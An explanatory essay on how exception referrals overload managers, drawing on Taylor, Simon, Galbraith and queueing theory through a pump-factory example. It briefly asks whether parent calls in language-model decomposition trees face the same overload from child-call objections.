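# Exception referral and managerial overload in organizations and in AI decomposition trees

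## Exceptions, superiors and limited attention

In the study of organizations, an exception is a situation that a worker has no rule for, or one in which the worker misses a required target. A referral, or escalation, passes the exception to the worker's superior for a decision. Firms, armies and public agencies all depend on referral because nobody can write rules in advance for everything that will happen. But there are few superiors, and every referral takes some of their limited time. Managerial overload occurs when referrals arrive faster than a superior can decide them properly.

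### A part that does not fit

Suppose a factory takes an order for forty pumps. Engineering draws the pump, purchasing buys the motors, and assembly bolts everything together. This division of labour is useful because draughtsmen, buyers and fitters each become good at one kind of work. It also creates interdependence, meaning that what one department does changes what another can do. Assembly can build the pump as drawn only if purchasing has bought the right motors.

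As long as everyone follows the rules and meets the targets, the departments hardly need to talk to coordinate their work. A rule specifies what a worker should do in a foreseen situation, such as tightening certain bolts to a set torque or rejecting any casting with a visible crack. A target sets a result and leaves the method to the worker, such as finishing eight pumps a week or producing motors for no more than $400 each.

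Then a fitter lowers the first motor onto its base plate and finds the bolt holes three millimetres out of line. No rule covers this, and the week's eight pumps are in doubt. She could drill new holes, which would take twenty minutes a pump. Purchasing could send the motors back and wait three weeks for others. An adapter plate would join the motor to the base plate, but it would lift the motor's shaft out of line with the pump's. Or engineering could change the drawing so that every later base plate fits the motors now in the store.

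From her bench, the fitter cannot tell which of these options is best. Drilling new holes beside the old ones might weaken the plate, and engineering has the load figures. The supplier may owe the factory a free replacement, or purchasing may have knowingly accepted a substitute; purchasing's files would show which. The customer may charge a penalty for late delivery, or may not need the pumps until spring. The departments' targets also conflict, since drilling spares purchasing an awkward argument with its supplier but lowers assembly's weekly count. Even if the fitter is cleverer than anyone above her, she is badly placed to choose, because the facts are scattered and most of the burden would fall on people who do not answer to her. So she refers the matter to the factory manager, who is in charge of all three departments.

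Herbert Simon gave the general case for having such a person in *Administrative Behavior* (1997, first published in 1947). Simon separates "horizontal" specialization, which divides the work itself, from "vertical" specialization, which divides decisions between the people who do the work and the people who supervise them. Vertical specialization helps people coordinate. In Simon's example, ten people set out to build a boat. If each follows a private plan, the boat will probably not be very seaworthy, and they would do better to all follow the same design, even a mediocre one. Vertical specialization also lets an organization pool expertise. Simon observes that a factory usually cannot combine one workman's sharp eye with another's steady hand, but it can often add a lawyer's knowledge to an engineer's and get a better decision. Finally, supervision lets owners or legislatures hold the operative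 staff to account for what they decide.

The first two reasons matter most in the pump factory. The manager can compare the load figures with the supplier's contract, and can then impose one answer on everybody. Simon goes further and calls vertical specialization "absolutely essential" wherever there is horizontal specialization, but the boat story doesn't fully support this. The ten builders do need a common plan, though they could vote on one or copy one from a book. Similarly, the fitter might settle the matter directly with the buyer. A common superior is the usual way to get a single decision out of several departments, but there are others, and an organization whose managers have run out of time has good reason to look for them.

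### Taylor's exception principle

Complaints about overloaded managers are older than Simon's theory. The phrase "exception principle" comes from *Shop Management* (Taylor, 1903), by Frederick Winslow Taylor, an American engineer known for timing and standardizing factory work. Taylor wrote that managers already used it in isolated cases, mostly without recognizing it as a principle that should extend to the whole of management.

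The principle appears twice in *Shop Management*, in rather different forms. One is in Taylor's account of "functional foremanship", which replaces the single foreman with several specialized bosses. A gang boss handles one stage of a job, a speed boss then takes charge of the workmen, and an inspector and a repair boss have their own duties. Taylor expected friction where one boss's duties end and another's begin. Two bosses who cannot settle a difficulty send for their over-foremen, who usually can. If the over-foremen also disagree, they refer the case to the assistant superintendent, who may spend much of the working day on such disputes, at least for a time. The rulings build up "the unwritten code of laws by which the shop is governed."

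A ruling on one dispute can serve as a rule for the next dispute of the same kind, so referrals should decrease as the code grows, which would ease overload. But this happens only if the disputes repeat. A factory that builds the same pump for ten years will settle the question of the bolt holes once, while one that designs a new machine for each customer will keep meeting misfits that no earlier ruling covers.

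Taylor's other passage is about information that flows upward whether or not anybody is stuck. He describes the head of a big firm who is "fairly swamped" by correspondence and reports, feels obliged to initial or stamp every item, and believes that this keeps him in touch with the business. Under the exception principle, he would receive only condensed, comparative summaries. An assistant would first go through them and point out every departure from past averages or from the standards, both the especially good and the bad. The manager could then see in a few minutes how the business was doing and spend the rest of the day on broader policy and on judging the important men under him.

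So exceptions can reach a manager in two ways. In the dispute between bosses, the people who hit the problem refer it upward. In the case of the reports, an assistant looks for anything unusual and passes it on. Both ways spare the manager the ordinary cases, but they depend on somebody lower down who can tell an ordinary case from an exceptional one. The reports also still have to be read, now by an assistant who has no more hours in the day than the manager.

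Taylor was not much troubled by this, because he expected good planning to keep exceptions rare. In his scheme, a planning department runs the works from day to day and issues written instructions for each job. Taylor thought that, in theory at least, the works could run smoothly with the manager and superintendent away for a month at a time. One man in a "rush order department" expedites parts that are spoiled or have developed defects. The misfit motor might well go to him, and he could chase a replacement, but someone else would still have to decide whether to drill, wait or redraw.

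Taylor also argued that most manufacturers employed too few people to do the thinking. He compared three of the largest and most successful companies in one line of business, in France, Germany and the United States, and found about one "non-producer" (such as a manager, clerk, foreman or draftsman) to every six or seven people who worked with their hands. A fourth works in the same business, notorious for bad management, had about one to eleven. Four companies are a very small sample, and Taylor's non-producers include watchmen and salesmen, who decide nothing about misfit parts. The figures are consistent with the idea that thin management goes with bad management, but they cannot show that the badly run works suffered from unanswered referrals.

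### Simon on attention and calculation

Taylor treated managerial overload largely as a bad habit that a sensible manager could give up. Simon's work gives a reason to expect trouble even when a manager has good habits. Economists of the time built their theories around "economic man", an imaginary decision-maker who compares the available options and picks the best. In *A Behavioral Model of Rational Choice*, Simon (1953) instead offered a model of choice for organisms with limited computational ability. In the version published two years later under the same title, he asked for a "fairly drastic revision" of economic man, and of the related "administrative man", to fit the information people can actually get and the calculations they can carry out.

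These limits are separate, and in the pump factory they affect different people. The fitter has too little information. The manager can collect the information but may be unable to work through it all. Suppose ten exceptions are open on the same morning, each with four possible answers, and the answers interact because they depend on the same machines, cash and delivery dates. There are 4 to the power of 10, or 1,048,576, combinations, which is more than any manager could compare in a morning. Instead, the manager takes the exceptions roughly one at a time, settles for an answer to each that seems good enough, and accepts that some of the answers will conflict.

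Simon later made the point in terms of attention. In his essay "Designing Organizations for an Information-Rich World" (1971), he wrote that "a wealth of information creates a poverty of attention". Conversable Economist's *Economics of Information Overload* (2015) reprints the line with some of the discussion that followed it. Jonaityte and Warglien begin their survey, *Attention and Organizations*, with the same passage, in which Simon goes on to argue that people must therefore allocate attention efficiently among the many sources that might consume it. According to *Information and Attention*, an essay on the 1971 talk, the abundance Simon had in mind came from broadcast television and the office photocopier.

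The photocopier made reports much easier to send but no easier to read. Referrals have the same imbalance, since the fitter can write "motor does not fit, please advise" in a minute, while the manager may need an hour to find out what happened and what to do about it. When sending a referral takes so much less effort than dealing with it, there is no reason to expect the number sent to match the number that anyone can read with care.

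### Programs and the cases they miss

Simon and James March, another organization theorist, connected these limits to rule-following in *Organizations* (1958). The central notion of their chapter "Cognitive Limits on Rationality" is the performance program, a rule of the form "if condition A occurs, do B." *Routine and reflexivity* (Koumakhov and Daoud, 2017) reconstructs the idea in detail. March and Simon place human responses on a continuum. At the routinized end, a situation calls up a response that the person learned earlier for situations of that class. At the other end, the person has no such response and must solve a problem, sometimes by inventing an answer from scratch. Programmed activity takes much less thought than unprogrammed activity.

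March and Simon wrote that the term "program" does not imply "complete rigidity", and Koumakhov and Daoud argue at length that many later scholars have misread Simon by treating programs as mindless drill. A program can tell a worker to search and let the next step depend on what the search turns up. A worker can also learn a program from training or experience, without written instructions, and then has discretion over how to apply it. The amount of judgment an organization lets its workers use directly affects the number of referrals, because it partly determines which cases count as exceptions. The fitter could have handled her problem herself under the rule "If a hole is out of line by less than five millimetres, drill a new one, unless the plate carries a lifting eye".

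In the reconstruction, people also classify a situation before they call up the program for its class, so things can go wrong even where good rules exist. A fitter who classes the misfit as an ordinary tight fit will file it down, and nobody above her will hear of it. Two departments may also class the same event differently because, on Simon's account, people in an organization most readily share a way of seeing things with those they work beside or with their own profession. Engineering may see a supplier's defect in the motor, while purchasing sees a mistake in the drawing. Each then follows its own program correctly, and the two programs conflict. A manager who receives this referral has to decide what happened before deciding what to do.

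Referrals therefore take unusual effort to resolve. The cases that programs can handle stay at lower levels, so those that reach the manager fall toward the problem-solving end of March and Simon's continuum. A manager who receives a tenth of the factory's decisions may have far more than a tenth of its thinking to do. Galbraith, who acknowledged Simon's theory of cognitive limits as the guiding influence on *Organization Design* (1974), built on this point to argue that growing uncertainty produces more exceptions than a hierarchy can handle.

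### The question about model calls

People who use language models now often divide work in a similar way. A model call is a single run of a language model, which takes in text and produces text. When a task is too large for one call, that call can split it into subtasks for other calls, which may split them again, forming a decomposition tree. The call that splits a task and later combines the answers is the parent call, and the calls that receive the subtasks are child calls. Every call has a bounded context, which is a limit on how much text it can read and use. An objection is a child call's report that its subtask is unclear, mistaken or impossible as given. For instance, if a parent call divides the writing of a program among twenty child calls, one may report that the database table it has to read from does not exist.

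An objection looks much like the fitter's note. It comes from one part of a divided task and concerns something the instructions did not cover, and the right response may depend on parts of the work that the child call was never shown. The parent call can read only a limited amount. Does a parent call that receives many objections face the same problem as a manager?

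## Galbraith's argument that uncertainty overloads the hierarchy

The best-known account of why managers run out of time comes from Jay Galbraith, an American organization theorist who in 1967 began studying how Boeing built its airliners. He wrote an early version of his theory in 1968, expanded it in the book *Designing Complex Organizations* (1973), and condensed it in the paper *Organization Design* (1974). A longer 1977 book, also titled *Organization Design*, included chapters on rewards and the organization's environment. In all four, he made much the same main claim, that the less an organization knows about its task before starting, the more information its decision-makers have to exchange during the work to reach a given level of performance.

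Galbraith calls this lack of knowledge "task uncertainty". Daft and Lengel (1986), in *Organizational Information Requirements, Media Richness and Structural Design*, quote his 1977 definition of it as the difference between the information a task requires and the information the organization already has. Uncertainty therefore depends on the organization as well as the task. A pump that is routine for one factory may present many unexpected problems for another that has never built one.

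According to Kamal's *Organization Design Book Review* (2009), Galbraith argues that the information an organization needs depends on the variety of its products, its division of labour, and its level of performance. A factory that makes six kinds of pump needs more information than one that makes a single kind. It also needs more if it splits the work among nine departments instead of three, because there are more ways for one department to disrupt another, or if customers want their pumps in four weeks rather than ten. A factory can therefore reduce its uncertainty without gathering more information if it promises slower delivery.

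### Rules, hierarchy and targets

*Organization Design* starts with a large organization whose specialists depend on each other but are too numerous to discuss everything among themselves. Rules are the easiest way to coordinate their work. But rules cover only situations that somebody foresaw, and rules for rare situations are often not worth writing and remembering.

So the organization adds a hierarchy, in which each exception goes to the lowest manager in charge of all the units it affects. A quarrel between two fitters over a crane goes to the assembly foreman, while the misfit motor goes to the factory manager. This works well as long as exceptions are rare. When they become common, the intermediate managers run out of time to pass facts up the hierarchy and decisions back down.

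At that point it is more efficient to let the people who already have the facts make the decisions. The organization does this by setting targets. The factory manager might fix the spacing of the bolt holes and the date for finishing the drawing, and leave the rest to engineering and purchasing. Targets also work only within limits, because whoever sets them has to know enough to choose ones the departments can meet. If purchasing cannot find a motor with the right spacing, it has to refer the target to the manager as an exception. An organization with targets still needs its rules and hierarchy, and all three together can fail if there is enough uncertainty.

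### The argument by steps

Galbraith's argument has four premises and a conclusion:

1. Uncertainty limits how much an organization can plan in advance.
2. An event that the plan did not cover needs a decision by someone who can see all the units it affects.
3. The person with that view is the units' common superior.
4. A superior can properly decide only a limited number of such cases in a given time.
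5. Therefore, as uncertainty rises, the hierarchy becomes overloaded.

Each premise is plausible as a generalization, and each fails in some ordinary cases.

Uncertainty doesn't always prevent planning. A factory may not know which of three motors its supplier will ship, but it can draw a base plate for each. Pilots don't know whether an engine will fail on a given flight, but they carry a checklist for it. Planning fails when nobody has thought of the situation, or when there are so many possible situations that preparing for them all would take more work than dealing with the few that happen.

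Not every unplanned event needs a wide view. Suppose the fitter's torque wrench breaks and there is a spare in the store. The factory may have no rule about broken wrenches, but the fitter can fetch the spare without asking a superior, because the breakage affects nobody outside assembly. Many exceptions are local like this, so the number of exceptions is a poor measure of the load on a superior.

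The claim about the common superior seems to me the weakest of the four. The assembly foreman can telephone the engineer who drew the base plate, and between them they know the load figures and the week's schedule. The factory manager starts out knowing less about the bolt holes than either of them. The manager can impose an answer, but that authority matters only if the foreman and the engineer disagree. Some units that depend on each other also have no common superior. The pump factory and its motor supplier are separate firms, so they must settle differences by negotiation or under their contract.

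The superior's time is limited, but that doesn't fix the number of referrals they can handle. If forty fitters report the same bad batch of motors, the superior can answer all of them with one decision. A ruling can also serve as a rule for later cases, as Taylor expected. The superior's load depends on how many different problems arrive and how much each affects the others.

Even if all four premises hold, the conclusion follows only if the organization adds capacity more slowly than the exceptions multiply. Hiring more managers works for problems inside one department, since two assembly foremen can hear about twice as many complaints as one. But a problem between assembly and purchasing still goes to the person in charge of both, and hiring more foremen doesn't give that person more time. So Galbraith's argument is strongest for problems that are new, that cross departments, and that the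 departments cannot easily settle themselves. These problems can badly overload a factory manager while the foremen below have time to spare. According to queueing theory, long delays begin well before the manager's time is completely full.

### Reducing the need for decisions

*Organization Design* offers four remedies for overload. Slack and self-contained tasks reduce the amount of information the organization has to process, while vertical information systems and lateral relations increase the amount it can process.

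Slack means spare time, stock or money, or a lower standard. If the pump factory quotes ten weeks for delivery instead of six, a motor that arrives three weeks late no longer endangers the delivery date, and nobody needs to refer the delay to a manager. A stock of spare motors has a similar effect, because assembly can continue while purchasing resolves the delay with the supplier. Slack also simplifies the exceptions that remain, since a manager can deal with purchasing's problem without rescheduling assembly. Galbraith's example is the job shop, a workshop that makes many different items to order. Job shops quote delivery times long enough to keep their scheduling simple enough to work out.

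Slack can make customers wait longer, tie up capital in stock, or, when a design standard is loosened, produce a worse pump. It can be hard to see who bears these burdens. *Achieving Integration Through Information Systems* (Galbraith, 1968) draws on John Rockart's study of medical clinics where each patient may need several specialists. One rural clinic made no advance schedule. A doctor examined each new arrival and sent the patient on to other doctors as needed, and the waiting lines kept every doctor busy. Patients treated the visit almost as a vacation, and local hotels were relatively cheap. In effect, the clinic used its patients as stock, which put little burden on the clinic because the patients supplied the spare time.

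Self-contained tasks make units less dependent on each other. The pump factory could replace its engineering, purchasing and assembly departments with a water-pump group and an oil-pump group, each with its own draughtsmen, buyers and fitters. The misfit motor would then go to the head of the water-pump group, who handles only one product. Disputes about whose drawing the engineers should finish first would disappear, because each group would have its own engineers.

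Separating the groups reduces specialization and scale. A buyer who bought only motors now has to buy castings as well, and the factory may need two large lathes, each idle half the time. The separation is also seldom complete. If both groups use the same crane or sell to the same customer, their conflicts still reach the factory manager.

### Replanning and information systems

A vertical information system is anything that gets more information to decision-makers, or gets it to them sooner or in a more usable form. It may consist of clerks, computers, better reports or extra assistants. Galbraith's case for such systems starts with the need to revise plans. Unexpected events make parts of a plan wrong, and each event requires an adjustment. After enough of these events, it is better to make a new plan than to keep adjusting the old one.

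Each new patch takes longer than the last because it has to be checked against all the earlier ones, whereas a new plan can address all the open problems together. Suppose, using made-up numbers, that patching the factory's plan for one exception takes an hour, plus a tenth of an hour to check the new patch against each earlier one. Then *n* patches take *n* + 0.1 × *n*(*n* − 1)/2 hours, so sixteen patches take 28 hours and seventeen take 30.6. If a completely new plan takes 30 hours, replanning becomes faster at the seventeenth exception. Without the checking, patching would stay faster until the thirtieth. This calculation ignores the harm from leaving exceptions open until the new plan is ready.

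When uncertainty is greater, the seventeenth exception arrives sooner, so the factory has to replan every month instead of every quarter, or every week instead of every month. In the 1968 paper, Galbraith calls this the "decay" of a schedule, as absences, breakdowns and rejected parts gradually undermine its assumptions.

The same paper distinguishes two ways to improve an information system, making its information more current and making it cover more of the organization. A dispatcher on the shop floor, who picks the next job whenever a machine becomes free, has current information, but only about his own department. He may start a long job without knowing that an urgent order from another department will interrupt it in an hour. Had he known, he could have done a 45-minute job first. A central schedule issued every two weeks would prevent this clash, but it becomes less accurate each day.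 Airline reservation systems such as American Airlines' SABRE had current and complete information, but this was very expensive in 1968.

A second clinic in Rockart's study paid for something similar. It was in a large city, where patients had other uses for their time and disliked waiting. A central staff of twenty booked appointments from lists of when each doctor was free. But patients missed appointments and doctors were called away, so doctors still lost fifteen minutes a day and patients waited thirty minutes per appointment. The clinic switched to a continuously updated system, which cost about $75,000 more a year.

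Galbraith warns that paying for more frequent reports can further overload the person at the top, unless the organization also pays for assistants or computers to help with the decisions. For example, daily reports won't help a factory manager who can't get through a weekly one.

### Lateral relations

Lateral relations let units settle shared problems without going through a common superior. The organization keeps its specialized departments but moves decisions down to the people who have the facts.

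The simplest form is direct contact, such as the foreman's telephone call to the engineer. If two departments call each other constantly, it may be worth giving one person a liaison role, carrying questions between them. These arrangements suit problems that involve two departments. A problem that involves eight departments has 28 possible pairs, and a series of telephone calls is a poor way to get eight people to agree. Galbraith recommends a task force for such problems, which brings together someone from each affected department and dissolves when the problem is over. If the problems keep coming, the organization can make the task force a permanent team.

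Teams may still fail to agree, or may agree on something that suits their members better than the firm. The next step is an integrating role, such as a product manager who is responsible for delivering one pump but doesn't command the engineers or buyers who work on it. Galbraith then adds managerial linking roles with more formal power, such as some control over budgets. The last step is a matrix, in which an engineer answers both to the head of engineering and to the manager of a particular pump.

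All of this takes up managers' time, and the later steps also make it less clear who is responsible. Kamal notes that the 1977 book treats unclear authority as a problem in its own right and proposes "responsibility charting", which sets out who is responsible for which decisions. A matrix can also send referrals back up the hierarchy, because when an engineer's two bosses disagree and neither gives way, the dispute goes to whoever is above them both.

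### Trading one remedy for another

Galbraith thinks the best remedy depends on an organization's circumstances, so each organization should compare the remedies' costs and choose the cheapest one or a combination. Boeing is his main example. On the 707 and 727, the company kept separate departments for functions such as design, fabrication and assembly, and put slack in the schedule to absorb surprises. After 1964 airlines wanted jets quickly, and each delay meant fewer sales, so Boeing cut the slack on the 737 and 747 while the work remained highly uncertain.

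On the 747, the company kept its functional departments instead of forming self-contained units for the tail, wing and body. It spent heavily on a central scheduling system similar to PERT, a technique for charting which jobs must wait for others. Galbraith reports the judgment that the gains from specialization exceeded the expense.

Galbraith's early attempt to find the same trade-offs across 32 research and development projects gave a less clear result. As he had predicted, projects with functional departments, heavy subcontracting and no PERT were the most likely to overrun. But the projects that did best also had heavy subcontracting and no PERT, although their staff reported to a project manager. He had no obvious explanation for this.

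Galbraith's 1974 paper adapts figures from Lawrence and Lorsch's *Organization and environment* (1967), a study of firms in the plastics, food and container industries, to compare one successful firm from each industry. Products introduced in the previous ten years made up 35% of the plastics firm's range, 20% of the food firm's and none of the container firm's. The share of managers in integrating roles was 22%, 17% and 0% respectively. The container firm used only rules, hierarchy, planning and direct contact, while the plastics firm also had teams at three levels and a department for integration.

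These figures show that lateral relations can be expensive, since more than one in five of the plastics firm's managers were employed to coordinate other people's work. The figures are much weaker evidence that uncertainty was the reason. With only three firms, the two rankings would be identical one time in six by chance. The firms also belong to different industries, so size, technology or profit margins might explain the pattern equally well. Because all three were successful, the comparison doesn't show what would have happened to a plastics firm without integrators. A better test of that would compare several plastics firms with similar rates of new products but different numbers of integrators. It would also help to know how many referrals their senior managers received, which Galbraith's table leaves out.

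### Are there only four remedies?

Galbraith presents his four remedies as exhaustive. An organization with more information than it can process must either reduce the amount or increase its capacity, which partly supports his claim. But this establishes only two categories of remedy, and there's no reason each should contain exactly two.

In the same paper, Galbraith mentions what is probably a fifth remedy, which is for the organization to act on its environment to make it more predictable. For example, the pump factory could sign a five-year contract that obliges its supplier to keep the bolt holes where they are. According to Kamal, the 1977 book discusses independent strategies, cooperative strategies and strategic manoeuvring under this heading. It also has a chapter on production smoothing, the problem of keeping output steady when demand rises and falls.

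Other candidates include dropping the factory's most troublesome pump from sale, teaching its fitters to read load figures so that they can decide for themselves when to drill, and using thresholds or quotas to limit which problems they may refer. One could stretch Galbraith's headings to cover these, for example by calling a dropped product a lower standard of performance, but then the list is exhaustive only because its headings are so loose. I don't think this weakens the theory much, because the overload argument depends only on the two broad categories.

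Galbraith's second and more important claim is that an organization that faces more uncertainty and chooses none of the remedies will automatically perform worse. For example, the factory manager might receive thirty referrals a week and have time for only twenty. If the fitters wait for answers to the other ten, some pumps will be late, and if they go ahead without answers, they will drill some plates they should have left alone. Either way, the factory ends up with slack that nobody chose, in the form of late deliveries or wasted plates.

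Unplanned slack is usually worse than planned slack. A customer who is told at the start that a pump will take ten weeks can plan around that date, but one who is told six weeks and waits ten may have a crew standing idle for a month.

Still, "automatically" is too strong. The manager may handle the extra ten referrals in the evenings, at least for a while. More importantly, the fitters may guess right. If the manager would have told them to drill anyway, leaving the referral unanswered does no harm and saves the manager an hour. Performance falls only if the superior's decisions are better, on average, than the ones subordinates would make on their own. That is likely where the facts are scattered across departments, and much less likely where fitters refer problems out of habit.

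### Is the theory unfalsifiable?

Galbraith also claims that an organization's information requirements and its capacity are "always matched", because performance will fall until they are. It is hard to see what a firm could do that would count against this theory, since Galbraith can explain good performance as a match by design and poor performance as a match through slack.

Van de Ven and Drazin (1984), in *The Concept of Fit in Contingency Theory*, found a similar problem across a family of theories. Contingency theories hold that organizations perform better when their structure fits their circumstances. Many early researchers assumed this. They showed that organizations with different tasks had different structures, but did not check whether those with the supposedly right structure performed better. More demanding tests, which examine how circumstances and structure jointly affect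 performance, have had mixed results.

The best reply on Galbraith's behalf is to treat "always matched" as an accounting identity. A household's spending always equals its income plus whatever it borrows or takes out of savings. This is true by definition, but it's still useful, because if spending rises and income doesn't, we know to look for new debt or smaller savings. Similarly, if a firm's uncertainty rises and its capacity doesn't, we should look for late deliveries, overspent budgets and poorer products.

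The theory's falsifiable prediction is that, among firms with equally uncertain tasks and equally demanding targets, those that make less provision for exceptions will miss their targets more often. To test this fairly, a researcher would have to measure uncertainty without counting exceptions or overruns, perhaps by the rate of new products, and fix the standard of performance in advance. All the remedies would have to be measured together, since a firm with no integrators may have plenty of stock instead. Van de Ven and Drazin use the term "equifinality" for the idea that several designs can be equally effective in the same circumstances. If it holds here, a weak correlation between uncertainty and any one remedy would be little evidence against the theory.

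Firms would then count as evidence against Galbraith if, as a group, they had no spare capacity, faced much more uncertainty than before, added none of the remedies, and still met the same targets. Such firms could exist, so the theory is falsifiable in this form. But under this reply, "always matched" no longer supports the theory. Boeing's switch from slack to central scheduling can't provide much support either, because Galbraith developed the theory while studying Boeing.

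### Problems that more data does not settle

Galbraith defines uncertainty as missing information, which suggests that somebody could find the missing piece. Daft and Lengel compare this kind of uncertainty to the game of twenty questions, where the player knows what to ask and each answer narrows the possibilities. They object that managers often face "equivocality", or ambiguity, instead. Managers in this situation have several conflicting interpretations of it and don't agree on what the question is.

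One of Daft and Lengel's examples is a proposal to buy another company. No data can settle whether the company would fit, so managers can only talk until they agree on what the problem is and whether the purchase would solve it. By contrast, if more clerks than usual are quitting, managers can survey them and find out why.

The pump factory could have both sorts of problem at once. Measuring the holes will show how far they are out of line. But suppose engineering believes the factory should buy motors to suit its pumps, while purchasing believes it should design pumps around the cheapest motors. The two departments could agree on every measurement and price and still disagree about what to do.

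This complicates Galbraith's advice to pick the cheapest remedy. Daft and Lengel arrange seven devices in order, from those that best resolve ambiguity to those that best supply data: group meetings, integrators, direct contact, planning, special reports, formal information systems and rules. A task force and a computerized scheduling system may both process a great deal of information, but even an expensive scheduling system won't settle a disagreement between engineering and purchasing, and a task force is a slow way to circulate stock levels. Daft and Lengel call their ordering tentative and acknowledge that nobody had tested it directly, though it agrees with earlier findings that managers prefer to discuss ambiguous matters face to face.

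They also trace uncertainty and ambiguity to different causes. Uncertainty arises when departments depend heavily on each other, because each has to keep adjusting to what the other does, while ambiguity arises when departments have different training and goals. Industrial engineers and mechanical engineers may need to exchange a great deal of information, but they think alike and can exchange most of it through schedules and databases. A scientist and a lawyer may need to meet even if they have little to coordinate. *A Summary and Review of Galbraith's Organizational Information Processing Theory* likewise concludes that how to design an organization depends on relations between people, departments and organizations as well as on task uncertainty.

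Ambiguous referrals probably take longer to resolve, because the manager has to bring people together and hear them out, so it takes fewer of them to cause overload. But a superior can end an argument without new data. Someone with authority over Simon's ten boat-builders, for example, could pick one of their plans. Hierarchy may therefore be most useful for some of the problems that information systems cannot help with.

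Schrader, Riggs and Smith (1993), in *Choice over Uncertainty and Ambiguity in Technical Problem Solving*, take the objection further by arguing that people partly choose how uncertain or ambiguous a problem is when they decide how to frame it. For example, people can frame the same coin toss in different ways. Most treat it as a known fifty-fifty risk. A more careful gambler might assume that the odds are fixed but unknown, and toss the coin many times to estimate them. A suspicious one might ask whether the coin is bent, or whether the way the other player throws it makes a difference, and would then have to work out which factors matter.

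If Schrader and colleagues are right, the number of referrals a manager receives does not depend on the task alone. The fitter can ask how far the holes are out of line, then measure them and drill new ones. Or she can ask why the motors keep failing to match the factory's drawings, which is a question for the factory manager. Schrader and colleagues suggest that organizations often push their members toward the narrower question, which limits them to solutions that fit what they already believe. If a factory does this, its manager will be less busy, but its fitters may keep drilling new holes for years.

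## How a referral channel fills up

Three quantities determine whether a manager is overloaded: the number of workers, how often each of them refers an exception, and how long the manager takes to decide each one. Multiplying them gives the load:

load = workers × exceptions per worker per day × handling time

If handling time is measured in days, the load is the number of days of work that arrive each day. Suppose the pump factory's manager takes 48 minutes over a referral, a tenth of an eight-hour day, so the manager's capacity is ten referrals a day. Suppose also that each fitter refers one exception a week, or 0.2 per working day. Twenty-five fitters then create 25 × 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.5 days of work a day, and forty-five create 0.9 days. Fifty create one full day, which is all the time the manager has, so with more than fifty the manager is saturated.

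Uncertainty can raise two of the three quantities at once. Exceptions become more frequent, and each may take longer to decide because the manager has no earlier ruling to copy. Since the quantities multiply, moderate increases in both can fill a manager's half-empty week. If twenty-five fitters refer 40% more exceptions and each exception takes 40% longer, the manager's load rises from 0.5 to 0.98.

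Managers also have other work to do. In *A Dynamic Comparison of Organization Design Alternatives*, Ohta, Montes and Yamamoto include this work in a queueing model of Galbraith's hierarchy, in which everyone starts out equally busy. When a share *p* of tasks then produces exceptions, the managers' load rises by a factor of 1 + *p*, while the workers' load stays the same. If everyone is busy 60% of the time without exceptions and half the tasks start to produce them, the managers will be busy 90% of the time. The workers will still be busy 60% of the time, so the factory would seem to have plenty of spare capacity to someone who looked only at the shop floor.

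Ohta and colleagues assume that every exception goes all the way to the top. This puts more load on the top than most hierarchies do, because a foreman usually settles some referrals and passes up the rest. Suppose each of five foremen receives eight referrals a day and passes up a fifth of them, so that the factory manager gets eight. If the foremen start passing up a quarter, perhaps because more of the problems involve two departments, the manager gets ten a day and has no time left, even though each foreman still receives eight.

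### Why delay comes before saturation

Comparing load with capacity shows when a backlog must grow, but not how long a fitter waits when the manager can still keep up. The simplest model of waiting has one manager, referrals that arrive at random, and handling times that vary at random around their average. If the manager can decide μ referrals a day and λ arrive, the average time between sending a referral and getting an answer is 1/(μ − λ) days. For a manager who can decide ten a day, this gives:

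| Referrals a day | Time busy | Average days to an answer | Average number open | Chance that ten or more are open |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 50% | 0.2 | 1 | 0.1% |
| 8 | 80% | 0.5 | 4 | 11% |
| 9 | 90% | 1 | 9 | 35% |
| 9.5 | 95% | 2 | 19 | 60% |
| 9.9 | 99% | 10 | 99 | 90% |

The average delay depends on the manager's spare capacity, μ − λ. Going from five referrals a day to nine uses up four-fifths of the spare capacity and makes the delay five times as long. Going from nine to nine and a half uses up half of what remains, which doubles the delay from one day to two.

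Nine referrals are open on average even though the manager is idle a tenth of the time. Arenas, Cabrales and colleagues (2008), in *Optimal information transmission in organizations*, explain that this happens because busy spells add to the queue, but the manager cannot save up idle time from quiet ones. Suppose four referrals arrive on Monday and fourteen on Tuesday. The average is nine a day, which is within the manager's capacity of ten. But the manager finishes Monday's four before lunch and cannot start on Tuesday's, so four remain open on Tuesday night. The manager will catch up if Wednesday is quiet, but the closer the average is to ten, the less often a quiet day comes before the next busy one.

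At exactly ten referrals a day, the formula divides by zero and the delay no longer settles around an average. The backlog grows slowly but without limit. A manager who starts with no open referrals can expect about 35 after 100 working days and about 70 after 400. At twelve a day, the backlog grows by two every day and passes 200 after 100 days.

### How far to trust the formula

The figures in the table rest on several assumptions. Referrals arrive independently and at a constant average rate. Handling times follow an exponential distribution, in which most are short and a few are very long. The queue has no length limit, fitters never withdraw a referral, and the manager works at the same pace however many referrals are open.

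Fitters get their answers sooner if handling times vary less. *Production Systems and Operations Management*, a set of course notes from the University of Missouri–St. Louis, gives an example in which five jobs arrive each day and each takes a sixth of a day on average. When the standard deviation of the job length is also a sixth of a day, a job waits 0.83 days before anyone starts on it. The wait falls to 0.44 days when the standard deviation is a twenty-fourth of a day, although the total work is the same.

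By the same formula, if the factory manager spent exactly 48 minutes on every referral, the average time to an answer would fall from 1 day to 0.55 at nine referrals a day, and from 2 days to 1.05 at nine and a half. Regular handling times therefore shorten the waits, but the extra half referral a day still nearly doubles them as the manager nears capacity. Handling times are also unlikely to be so regular, because the referrals that reach a manager are mostly cases that no rule covers, and these can take five minutes or a week.

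The assumption that referrals arrive independently is also doubtful, because a bad delivery of motors can produce a dozen referrals in one morning. A cluster like this lengthens the queue unless one ruling settles every referral in it.

The assumption of a constant pace matters most, and it could be wrong in either direction, since people may speed up or slow down as the queue grows. Golub and McAfee (2009), in *Firms, queues, and coffee breaks*, assume that people work faster when the queue is long, partly because they take fewer breaks and want to clear the morning's pile by evening. In their model, doubling the queue halves the time needed to get each job ready for processing. This would help a manager who had been working at a comfortable pace, but the queue in the model still grows without bound as the work in progress approaches a certain fraction of capacity, and beyond that point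 it never settles.

A long queue can also slow a manager down. Suppose each open referral takes up two minutes of the manager's day in telephone calls from fitters asking when they will get an answer. Nine open referrals would take only 18 minutes, but 24 would take 48, enough to reduce the manager's capacity from ten referrals a day to nine. If nine arrive each day, the manager then has no spare capacity, and any further growth in the queue tends to reduce capacity again and make the queue longer still. In the simple queue, a manager who receives nine a day has 24 or more open about 8% of the time. So this manager will probably be overwhelmed eventually, even though the load is only 90% of the nominal capacity.

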